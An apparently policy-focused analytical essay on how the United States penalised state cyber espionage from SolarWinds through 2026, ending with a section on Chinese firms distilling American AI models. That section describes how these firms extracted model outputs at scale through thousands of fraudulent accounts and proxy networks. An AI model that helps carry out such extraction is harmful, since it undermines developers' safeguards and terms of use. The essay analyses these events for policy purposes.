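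The longest sanctions list concerned the election, not SolarWinds. Fortune's *A look at new Biden Administration sanctions against Russia* (2021) counts 16 people and 16 organisations on it, including websites that Treasury accused of spreading disinformation. ABC7 News' *Biden says he warned Putin he could have gone further* also presents the package as a response to reports that Russia had offered the Taliban bounties for killing American soldiers. But an official on the background call said the measures were not specifically tied to the bounties, because intelligence agencies had only low to moderate confidence in those reports.

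The administration said other parts of its response would "remain unseen". Paul Kolbe, a contributor to *Debate*, presumed these were cyber operations against Russian intelligence networks. Nothing public shows whether they took place.

The public response was deliberately moderate. Biden said he could have gone further but chose to be proportionate, and he had offered President Putin a summit two days earlier. But ASCF's *In Punishing Russia for SolarWinds, Biden Upends U.S. Convention on Cyber Espionage* (2021), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article, cites analysts and former officials who thought the package broke with years of American tolerance for cyber espionage.

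### Which line had Russia crossed?

On the background call, a reporter asked why SolarWinds deserved such a response when the United States also spies through computer networks. An official gave three reasons. First, the compromise was so broad that it threatened national security and public safety. Second, hackers inside a network can switch from spying to disruption faster than a defender can react, and Russia had a record of recklessness. Third, the cleanup was unusually expensive for the victims, which were mostly private companies. None of these reasons concerned what Russia had learned from the agencies' files.

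Robert Chesney, a law professor, looked for a rule in Treasury's longer explanation and did not find one. Scale alone could not be the test, because other operations had been as large. Russia's record of destructive operations belonged mainly to the GRU, while the SVR was better known for quiet collection. Earlier attacks through software suppliers had not provoked a similar response. A ban on spying on governments or banks would also rule out much of what American agencies do. A limit based on clean-up costs seemed unworkable, since a spy could hardly estimate them in advance. Chesney thought the administration might have acted without agreeing on a rule, and he suspected that months of headlines had pressured it to look tough.

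Just Security's *SolarWinds* (2021) argues that the administration had offered several factors rather than a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable spying, and that together these factors distinguished SolarWinds from the OPM theft. The article adds two more, the risk to software supply chains and the theft of FireEye's tools, which other hackers could use if they became public. It supports the response, particularly because access gained for spying can also be used for disruption, but criticises officials for not explaining which factors were necessary or how much each mattered. Canada cited another factor, that the public might lose confidence in software updates. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman, said that SolarWinds had "all the trappings of traditional espionage" and asked Biden to explain the new policy.

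Jack Goldsmith had rejected the case for retaliation in December 2020, in his Dispatch article *Self-Delusion on the Russia Hack*. As in the OPM debate, he objected that the United States does the same kind of spying, and concluded that it had "no principled basis to complain". He noted that Obama had not retaliated for the 2014 intrusions by the same Russian agency. Goldsmith was mainly attacking calls for a military response, but his argument about hypocrisy applies to sanctions too.

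The United States' own hacking particularly undermines the administration's second reason for the sanctions, that Russia's access could become disruptive. Under a policy called Defend Forward, US Cyber Command keeps a presence in adversaries' networks so that it can disrupt their operations. Goldsmith cited reports that it had planted potentially crippling malware in Russia's electricity grid, so Moscow could make the same complaint about the United States. He preferred to explore an agreement under which both countries would limit their hacking, though he admitted that it would be hard to verify.

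Lonergan (2021), in *Was SolarWinds a Different Type of Cyber Espionage?*, found that the official description did not fully match the evidence. The malware had reached a great many networks, but the hackers seemed to want specific data, including emails. Lonergan argued that Neuberger had not clearly separated spying from disruption, and that the two require different responses. Better defences and counterintelligence can limit spying, while threats of retaliation are better suited to deterring an attack that has not happened yet.

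In the Quincy Institute's *Biden Sanctions Russia for Cyber Espionage While Remaining Silent over Israeli Cyberattack* (2021), Anatol Lieven made the broader but overstated claim that no state had ever before imposed sanctions over espionage. The United States had sanctioned Iranians in the Monica Witt case in 2019, though that case involved an American defector and caused little argument about American practice. World Politics Review's *Biden’s Sanctions Targeting Russian Cyber Behavior Could Backfire* warned that the precedent could later hurt the United States, given its own cyber capabilities.

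The most defensible way to distinguish the SolarWinds operation from other spying is by its method. To reach about a hundred targets, the SVR put a backdoor into the networks of thousands of organisations that it had no interest in, and each of them then had to check its systems. Most spying, including the OPM theft, does not involve this. A state could adopt a rule against such methods without giving up espionage. Lonergan suggested limits on large-scale targeting of supply chains, provided that the United States observed them too. The Biden administration did not promise to observe such limits.

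Morrison Foerster read the sanctions as a signal that espionage should not impose millions of dollars in costs on thousands of private companies. On that reading, the United States publicly penalised the operation, which also stole from the government, partly because of the burden on companies. A quiet theft from a single agency would have met few of the criteria that officials listed.

### Microsoft Exchange

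In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in the version of Exchange, Microsoft's email software, that organisations run on their own servers. They planted web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server remotely. In March Krebs on Security estimated that the hackers had broken into at least 30,000 American organisations, many of them small businesses and local governments.

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, thought the campaign had begun as targeted espionage and then become "reckless and dangerous", according to Fortune (2021). The hackers had planted web shells indiscriminately, and criminals could use them to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some experts who regarded SolarWinds as normal spying thought this went too far. In April the FBI obtained a court order to remove web shells from hundreds of American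 servers, but this did not penalise the hackers.

On 19 July the United States blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) for the Exchange hack and accused the ministry of maintaining a network of "criminal contract hackers". Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO joined in the criticism. The same day, the Justice Department unsealed charges against four Chinese nationals, three of them MSS officers, but for an earlier campaign that ended in 2018. So the only American penalty for the Exchange hack was the damage to China's reputation. A commentary in Lawfare, a website on national-security law that Chesney co-founded, called the lack of sanctions a "major strategic oversight" and argued for sanctions on the MSS's contractors and on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets.

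Officials gave two explanations for not sanctioning China. One said that the allies had not agreed on punishing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US: Biden declined to sanction China for cyberattacks*. An official quoted in the Henry Herald was franker, saying "we are far more entangled with China than we are with Russia", which left less room for sanctions. The official added that the threat of sanctions had led Xi to negotiate in 2015, and that new ones were being discussed. But Jen Psaki, by then Biden's press secretary, denied that economic ties would prevent further retaliation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s response to China hack seen as tepid*.

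The point about allies is not very convincing, because they had supported the SolarWinds attribution with statements and Washington had imposed sanctions without waiting for them to do the same. Economic exposure better explains why the United States sanctioned Russia but not China, and it had also worried officials who considered sanctions over OPM. In April, Chesney had given two other reasons why China would probably escape similar treatment. It did not have Russia's record of destructive attacks, and Exchange had attracted less attention in the United States.

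By the administration's other tests, Exchange was the stronger case for sanctions. The hackers broke into far more organisations than the SVR had, private victims again bore much of the cost, and the web shells created an immediate risk of disruption. Yet the United States imposed sanctions on Russia but not on China, so the attacker's identity seems to have mattered more in 2021 than the victim's. The outcome also does not fit well with the idea that the United States protects companies more readily than its own agencies, because so many of the Exchange victims were private.

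### What the SVR did next

In April 2021, US officials threatened Russia with "substantial and lasting costs" if its behaviour continued or escalated. Later that month, Kolbe predicted that the sanctions would have little effect on Russian hacking and that Moscow would accept a measured response as a routine consequence of it.

The SVR was active again within weeks. In May Microsoft reported that the same hackers had taken over a mailing account of the US Agency for International Development and used it to send malicious emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organisations. In October Microsoft described a larger campaign against companies that sell or manage cloud services for others. Since May the hackers had targeted more than 140 of these companies and broken into as many as 14. The approach resembled both SolarWinds and APT10's attacks on managed service providers.

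Microsoft also said that between July and mid-October it had warned 609 customers of nearly 23,000 hacking attempts by the group, more than it had reported for all state hackers in the previous three years. Few of the attempts succeeded, and better detection may account for part of the increase. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the service had become more cautious. An administration official dismissed the October campaign as unsophisticated and said that basic precautions could have stopped it. The government did not announce new sanctions over it.

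Lawfare's podcast *When Red Lines Fade Away* summarises Goldsmith's earlier complaint that American administrations had promised "consequences" for Russian hacking for at least five years but seldom seemed to deliver them. He argued that each empty threat makes the next one less credible. This threat was also vague, because officials had never said whether ordinary spying by the SVR would count as continued bad behaviour, or only another operation on the scale of SolarWinds.

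If the sanctions were meant to stop the SVR from spying, they failed. They may instead have been meant to discourage mass compromises or a switch to disruption. The later record is consistent with success on those aims but does not demonstrate it, because the SVR had little history of destructive attacks before the sanctions.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR had broken into its corporate email. Starting in November 2023, the hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that did not require two-factor authentication. From there they reached the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff. They first searched the emails for what Microsoft knew about them. In March Microsoft said the hackers had used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to access some of its source code and internal systems.

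In April CISA revealed that the hackers had also taken emails between Microsoft and federal agencies, and it ordered those agencies to find and replace exposed passwords. As in the cases before SolarWinds, the government publicly responded with repairs and announced no sanctions or charges. By then the United States had used the order Biden signed in April 2021 to impose far heavier sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so it had fewer economic penalties left to threaten Moscow with over hacking.

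## 2023 to 2026: sanctions for the Treasury breach, then restraint during the trade truce

In May 2023 hackers in China began reading the email of American officials who dealt with China, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. They had obtained a signing key, the secret number Microsoft's servers use to certify that a user has logged in, so they could forge proof of a login without a password. Microsoft had issued the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software made the forgeries work on government mailboxes too. The hackers copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department before its staff noticed in June.

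This was plainly traditional espionage, and the Biden administration treated it that way. Secretary of State Antony Blinken raised it with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in July, and Raimondo complained in person when she visited Beijing in August. The administration announced no sanctions or charges. A federal review board blamed Microsoft's poor security, and Microsoft began giving agencies the detailed activity logs it had sold as an extra. Biden met Xi in California that November, but the official summary of the meeting did not mention cyber issues, according to *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

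Eighteen months after the email theft became public, the same administration sanctioned a Chinese hacker for breaking into the Treasury Department.

### The Treasury breach and Salt Typhoon

In late 2024 hackers entered the Treasury's network through BeyondTrust, a security company that worked for the department. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches* reports that they could read unclassified documents on staff workstations. Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* reports that they reached thousands of files on hundreds of computers used by officials, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen.

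The government was already dealing with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers obtained call records and unencrypted messages, as well as audio and data from prominent officials, including President-elect Donald Trump. An FBI official cited by CNAS thought they had probably taken information on nearly every American. The victims were private companies, but the purpose looks like traditional espionage, since an intelligence service can use phone records to learn who talks to whom.

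Treasury responded to both intrusions on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), for the breach of the department's own network. It also announced sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company with strong ties to the ministry, over Salt Typhoon.

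Treasury presented these sanctions as part of a series that began in March 2024 and continued under Trump:

| Date | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024 | Wuhan Xiaoruizhi and two employees | Hacking by the group APT31 |
| 10 December 2024 | Sichuan Silence and one employee | Breaking into firewalls |
| 3 January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group | Hacking by the group Flax Typhoon |
| 17 January 2025 | Yin Kecheng | The Treasury breach |
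| 17 January 2025 | Sichuan Juxinhe | Salt Typhoon |
| March 2025 | Zhou Shuai and his company, Shanghai Heiying | Selling stolen data and access to networks |

All of these sanctions targeted contractors or their staff, not the MSS itself. They also covered any company in which sanctioned people or organisations held a combined stake of at least 50%. The sanctions could hurt a security company that wanted foreign customers or American software, but Yin probably had little to lose in the United States.

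Still, the United States had imposed a public penalty for spying on a single federal department. SolarWinds had affected thousands of organisations and the Monica Witt case had involved an American defector, whereas the Treasury hackers, as far as is known, only copied files. Scale does not explain the penalty, because the 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was far larger and the United States imposed no penalty for it.

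Several things had changed by 2025. Treasury had begun sanctioning Chinese contractors regularly, and investigators had connected the breach to a named person. The outgoing administration would not have to manage China's reaction. The victim was also the department that runs the sanctions programme, and its deputy secretary, Adewale Adeyemo, promised to pursue hackers "who have targeted the Treasury Department specifically". The public evidence does not show which of these factors mattered most.

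### Unauthorised access becomes a ground for sanctions

The legal basis for sanctioning Yin came from Executive Order 14144, which Biden had signed one day earlier, on 16 January (text in U.S. House of Representatives, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025). Section 9 amended the 2015 sanctions order, which had covered theft of information only when the thief sought commercial advantage or private gain.

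The new clause lets Treasury sanction people responsible for "gaining or attempting to gain unauthorized access" to a computer. It lists the possible victims, including "the United States". The people directing the activity must be at least partly abroad, and the activity must pose a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The clause does not require a particular motive. A failed attempt can qualify, and Treasury does not have to show that anyone copied a file.

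Biden also loosened other parts of the 2015 order:

- For the harms listed in the order, such as disrupting a network, the activity now has to pose only a threat, where the 2015 text required a significant one.
- The clause on theft still requires commercial advantage or private gain, but the theft no longer has to be significant. It also covers intellectual property and confidential business information, which is broader than the trade secrets in the 2015 text.
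- The clause on foreign companies that knowingly receive or use stolen material has the same broader coverage.
- Treasury can sanction the leaders, senior executives and directors of a body that carried out any of the listed activities. On its face, this would allow sanctions on the minister who runs the MSS.

Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe under the clause about harm to computers that support critical infrastructure, not the new access clause, although Salt Typhoon was known for spying rather than shutting anything down. The department seems to have counted the compromise of the phone companies' equipment as harm in itself. This broad reading makes the clause useful against spies who leave their victims' services running.

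Trump kept these powers. His order of 6 June, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), deleted several of Biden's security requirements for federal agencies and software suppliers, but made only one change to the sanctions criteria, replacing "any person" with "any foreign person". SecurityWeek quotes the administration as saying this would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents and clarify that sanctions did not apply to election-related activities. The second claim is puzzling because the order kept a clause on foreign interference in elections.

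An intrusion like the OPM theft would now fit the access clause easily, so the government could no longer blame the order's wording if it chose not to impose sanctions. But the clause permits sanctions but doesn't require them, and Treasury must consult the attorney general and the secretary of state before using it. The clause also makes no exception for the ordinary spying that American agencies do abroad, so the old objection about hypocrisy remains.

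### Twelve contractors and officers

In March 2025, early in Trump's second term, the Justice Department announced charges against twelve Chinese nationals. The Iranian news site Tabnak lists them as eight employees of the technology company i-Soon, two officers of the Ministry of Public Security (which runs China's police), and two members of the hacking group APT27. The APT27 members were Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai.

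According to prosecutors, i-Soon sold hacking to the Chinese state. Its staff broke into email accounts, phones, servers and websites, sometimes on an agency's orders and sometimes on their own initiative, hoping to find a buyer. The company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries across 31 provinces and regions. It charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The targets in the wider case included government bodies, defence contractors, universities, religious groups, human rights organisations, and news outlets critical of the Chinese government.

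The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*, published as prosecutors unsealed the charges against Zhou and Yin, describes Zhou as a data broker who had sold stolen data and network access since at least 2018. In 2020 he appeared to be working from a list of requirements that Treasury thought almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence. The list covered telecommunications and border-crossing data, and information on public servants and people in the media and religious research. In early 2021 he arranged the sale of documents stolen from an American defence contractor that held a security clearance.

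The American victims of Yin and Zhou's partnership included technology companies, a communications provider, a university health system, a defence contractor and a county government. Investigators traced the virtual servers used in the Treasury breach to accounts that Yin and his associates set up. When Treasury sanctioned Zhou, it used the new access clause again, so both administrations had applied it within two months.

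The old worry that other countries might charge NSA staff in return was by then a weaker reason not to bring charges, since prosecutors had already charged MSS officers in 2021. Contractors were also easier to present as criminals than officers acting on orders. Zhou, for example, sold stolen documents, even if his customers wanted them for traditional espionage. The State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to his or Yin's arrest or conviction.

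The charges covered both government and private victims, as in the APT10 case of 2018, so they do not show what prosecutors would have done about a theft from the government alone. The January sanctions on Yin are better evidence on that point.

### The halted sanctions

The United States had by now sanctioned several of the MSS's contractors, and the next step would have been to sanction the ministry itself. In early December 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing several American officials and others familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had planned to do this over Salt Typhoon but had stopped so as not to derail its trade truce with China. Reuters' account of the report, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, adds that the administration had also decided against major new export controls. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House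 did not immediately comment.

Trump and Xi had reached the truce in South Korea on 30 October, after months of tension over American tariffs. Washington agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese imports. In return, China held off on a licensing system for exports of rare earth metals and the powerful magnets made with them. China supplies most of the world's rare earths, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

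Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* gives the administration's case for putting trade first. An American official said the government was committed to mutually beneficial trade "without compromising on our national and economic security", and pointed out that controls on Nvidia's most advanced AI chips remained in place. Under the truce, China had also agreed to restrict fentanyl ingredients, buy American farm products and keep exporting rare earths. The administration had to weigh these gains against sanctions that might not have reduced Chinese spying at all.

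Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their criticism of China during economic negotiations. He said the United States could still use indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations. But he worried that the country had made itself "a big target", and hoped the pause was only a short-term tactic.

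Trump's first administration had reportedly dropped sanctions on Chinese companies in 2018 for the same reason. Xi's wish for a smooth state visit had given Obama leverage in 2015, but China had the stronger position in 2025 because it could cut off supplies that American industry needed immediately.

The United States was also weakening some of the defences that might have compensated for the lack of punishment. Axios reports that the Federal Communications Commission had just repealed security rules it had adopted for phone companies after Salt Typhoon. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had lost more than a third of its staff that year, though it planned to hire again. According to CNAS, the law that protected companies when they shared information about hacking with the government had lapsed. Congress included millions of dollars for US Cyber Command's operations in the annual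 defence bill, but any use of that money against China would probably have been secret.

In March 2025 the administration announced charges and sanctions involving the man blamed for the Treasury breach. Axios overlooked these when it wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the recent Chinese intrusions into government agencies, though its description fits the period after the truce better. Sanctions on the MSS would have been more serious than any against its contractors, partly because foreign banks and companies that dealt with the ministry might have risked penalties too.

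### Trump's remarks and the argument over silence

Trump had treated spying between governments as normal well before the truce. When an interviewer asked him in June 2025 about Chinese hacking of phone companies and theft of intellectual property, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do." That August he said of the Russian hackers who had allegedly broken into the American court system, "They're good at it, we're good at it, we're actually better at it." Both remarks appear in CyberScoop's *While White House demands deterrence, Trump shrugs*.

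Two of his officials took a different position. Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on the National Security Council, said in May 2025 that the government had to find a way to tell China that its hacking was unacceptable. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in autumn 2025 that the United States had not done "a tremendous job" of sending that message.

On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks and spying with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) quotes him as saying "What they do, we do too" and "We spy like hell on them too." Reporters also asked about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that officials accuse of hiding in power and water systems so that it can sabotage them in a war over Taiwan. Trump replied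 that "you don't know that", though he thought it very possible.

Earlier officials, such as James Clapper after the OPM theft, had said much the same about espionage. Trump's answer about Volt Typhoon was a bigger departure, because previous administrations had treated preparing for sabotage as quite different from spying.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls the remarks unprecedented and reads them as an admission that the two countries behave alike. It says the administration had still not responded to Salt Typhoon in proportion to its scale. The administration's new cyber strategy put deterrence first and emphasised offensive operations. It did not name China as a priority threat, although US intelligence agencies rank China as the most active one.

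Chinese intrusions had continued in the meantime. In 2025 hackers working for the Chinese state exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to take data from several federal agencies. Others had long-term access to the systems of F5, which supplies security products to the government and most large American companies. Before trade talks that summer, Chinese hackers impersonated John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, in messages that delivered malware to trade groups, law firms and government agencies. CNAS cites analysts who thought the hackers wanted an advantage in the talks.

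CNAS argues that only the president can make the American position clear to Xi, because power in China is so concentrated at the top. If the president stays silent, it says, warnings from the FBI may even suggest weakness. Xi may also not recognise secret cyber operations as a response unless an American leader publicly explains their purpose, and China would then take the silence to mean that the United States had accepted its hacking.

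This is plausible, but CNAS's own examples suggest that presidential statements are not enough. Biden raised China's targeting of critical infrastructure with Xi in 2024, and the SharePoint intrusions came the next year. Such statements may need a credible threat of penalties to work, and the reported decision to halt the sanctions weakened that credibility more than Trump's remarks did.

Michael Daniel, formerly Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, doubts a penalty would have worked either. He told CyberScoop that deterring espionage was "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Erica Lonergan, who had criticised the official case for the SolarWinds sanctions, said that to deter spying, a threat must outweigh the very large value of the information. The United States also has trouble making such threats believable because it is known to spy too. Christopher Painter, the State Department's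 senior cyber official under Obama, was more concerned by the gap between what Trump and his staff say about hacking. If the president calls it normal, China has good reason to believe him over officials who call it intolerable.

James Siebens of the Stimson Center, another think tank, thought Trump might still respond forcefully to an attack that killed people. That would fit the older American practice of reserving strong responses for disruption. But Trump's comments gave China no reason to expect a penalty for quietly copying government files.

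### QScan and QTRouter

In early September 2026 the Justice Department publicly accused a Chinese contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, of hacking federal agencies and seized some of its infrastructure. The company employed a hacking group called QTFY, according to court documents unsealed in southern California and summarised in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*. The group created both platforms. The company's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army.

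QScan searched large numbers of computers for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The company's system also hid its customers' activity among ordinary household internet traffic. Damon Rouse, an engineer at the network company Lumen who had studied such services for months, called it the most complete he had seen. But he noted that a business with paying customers leaves a paper trail, according to The Indian Express. The company had advertised for engineers who could work on "large-scale penetration projects".

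Early headlines listed NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department among the agencies involved, but the hackers did not get into all of their targets. A fuller account in The Indian Express, based on the FBI's affidavit and a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command, separates some of the successes from the failures:

| Date | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | NASA | Failed attempt through a flaw in remote-access software |
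| May 2024 | Defence contractors, financial institutions and universities | Data theft |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices | Intrusions |
| March 2026 | The Senate and a hospital | Scanning and failed attempts |

The laboratory intrusions were probably the most serious for the government, because the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the country's most powerful computers. Officials did not name the three laboratories, and the overall damage was unclear. The public response came nearly two years after these intrusions.

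The FBI seized three internet domains with court authorization. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) explains that both platforms had domain names written into their code, so the programs had to contact those addresses to work. Once the FBI controlled the addresses, the hackers lost the connection. To recover, they would have to register new domains and change the software, and by then defenders would know what to look for.

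This counts as a small penalty because the FBI took away something the contractor used to serve its customers. When it removed web shells from American servers in 2021, it was repairing the victims' machines. Uren thinks such operations are worth doing but expects Beijing to keep using these networks because they are so useful.

Press accounts of the seizure do not mention charges or sanctions against the company. Yet the case fitted the access clause of January 2025 well, because the hackers had broken into government laboratories and officials had publicly linked them to the MSS and the army. A domain seizure was much less likely than sanctions on the MSS to upset the trade truce. The Chinese embassy said it was unfamiliar with the details and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China".

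### October to December 2026

In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI promised to "impose cost" on cyber adversaries. On 8 October the government seized seven more domains, which it linked to Integrity Technology Group, the Beijing company that Treasury had sanctioned in January 2025. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used By China-Linked Hackers To Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) describes two tools. Microscan looked for weaknesses in the networks of targets such as a South Carolina power company and airports in Japan and Poland. FishHub delivered malware through deceptive messages, and about 20 Taiwanese universities were confirmed victims.

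The company had already been penalised twice. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled its network of more than 200,000 infected devices, even though the hackers tried to stop the operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Sanctions followed four months later. But in March 2026 investigators found a server hosting one of the company's tools, and a login page for its other tool was still working that September. The two penalties may have made the company's work more expensive, but they did not put it out of business. The Justice Department again announced no charges.

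The government also used seizures to counter traditional spy recruitment. In June 2026 it took over 13 websites of sham consulting firms that suspected Chinese agents had used to approach Americans with security clearances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents*. Like the seizures in hacking cases, this disrupted the operation without directly penalising a Chinese agency.

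The administration still imposed other sanctions. In September it sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language criminal marketplace, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. In October it sanctioned people and an organisation behind a North Korean state scheme to place IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, as CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* reports. That month it also sanctioned five Chinese entities over trade secrets taken from Google, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The restraint during the truce therefore applied specifically to the Chinese state and its hacking contractors, rather than to every Chinese target.

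In late November the White House announced a package of cybersecurity measures after a run of attacks on American companies and intrusions into CIA, FBI and Department of Agriculture networks. According to Wattan News Agency, a Palestinian outlet, the package included sanctions on four entities accused of ransomware attacks, a ban on importing foreign internet routers, and new security standards for federal systems. On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a three-month campaign to help companies, utilities and government agencies resist attacks that use AI. The campaign aims to strengthen defences and bring the FBI in sooner after an attack (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). It is a form of deterrence by denial and imposes no penalty on the attackers.

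The White House also announced that the Justice Department had charged twelve Chinese hackers and law enforcement officers over intrusions into American agencies. EconoTimes' *White House Says Department of Justice Charged 12 Chinese Hackers* (2026) notes that the release did not name the accused, but Tabnak identifies them as the i-Soon employees, police officers and APT27 hackers charged in March 2025. The case was already twenty months old and predated the trade truce, though Wattan treated it as a new accusation.

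## 2025 and 2026: the response to AI technology taken from companies

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable models of its time. The nearest cases are thefts of other AI technology from American companies. A Google engineer copied designs for the machines on which Google trains its models, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to American companies and the White House, Chinese developers trained their own models on the answers of American ones. They faced accusations and threats, but by early December 2026 the United States had apparently announced no sanction or export listing over the practice.

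### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until its answers closely resemble the teacher's. The developer can also use the teacher to score the student's answers, and train the student to score higher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about outsiders who distil a company's model secretly, in breach of its terms of use.

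A thief who copies a model's weights has to reach the machine that stores them, and he leaves with the whole model. Someone who distils a model uses the same service as paying customers and learns only from its answers, without seeing the weights. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) reports that the White House conceded in April 2026 that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Distillation also requires computing power for the training and continued access to the model, which the owner can try to cut off. Stolen weights would work immediately, and the owner could not take them back.

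Distillation is therefore a milder provocation than stealing weights, and the suspects are companies rather than intelligence officers. A weak American response to distillation does not prove that the response to stolen weights would also be weak.

### What the companies disclosed

Suspicion began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

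In February 2026 three American developers made more detailed accusations. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had disguised their access by routing it through third parties. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

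MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only a small remainder. The companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which ran large networks of accounts and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

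These claims came from competitors with an interest in the outcome. They are good evidence that Chinese developers collected outputs on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much the outputs improved any Chinese model. *The Case for Imposing Costs* argues for sanctions, yet it accepts that outsiders can hardly measure that improvement.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum to federal agencies known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, based principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. This was the government's own public attribution, though it named no company.

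Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on better defences. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. Only this last promise raised the possibility of a penalty, and it did not commit the government to one. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggested that the administration might consider export controls, diplomatic protests or narrow restrictions on technology.

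On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message of protest, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing three weeks later.

In June a presidential memorandum directed officials including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft or copying. GovExec (2026) reports that it also covered data-centre security. This was deterrence by denial, and unlike most of the distillation measures, it would help protect against theft of the weights themselves.

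### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress was meanwhile considering a more formal process. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), sets out these steps:

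- Within 180 days, the government would assess which companies or people from China, Russia or certain other countries had carried out "model extraction attacks", and who had sold them fraudulent accounts. It would also identify any foreign government agency that had given them material help.
- It would publish the attackers' names and report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years.
- An interagency committee would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. For the companies at issue here, the department would probably refuse most licences.
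- The president could freeze the offenders' property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most of the sanctions orders of the previous decade.

The committee amended the bill to give the Commerce Department the duties that Huizenga had first assigned to the State Department, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

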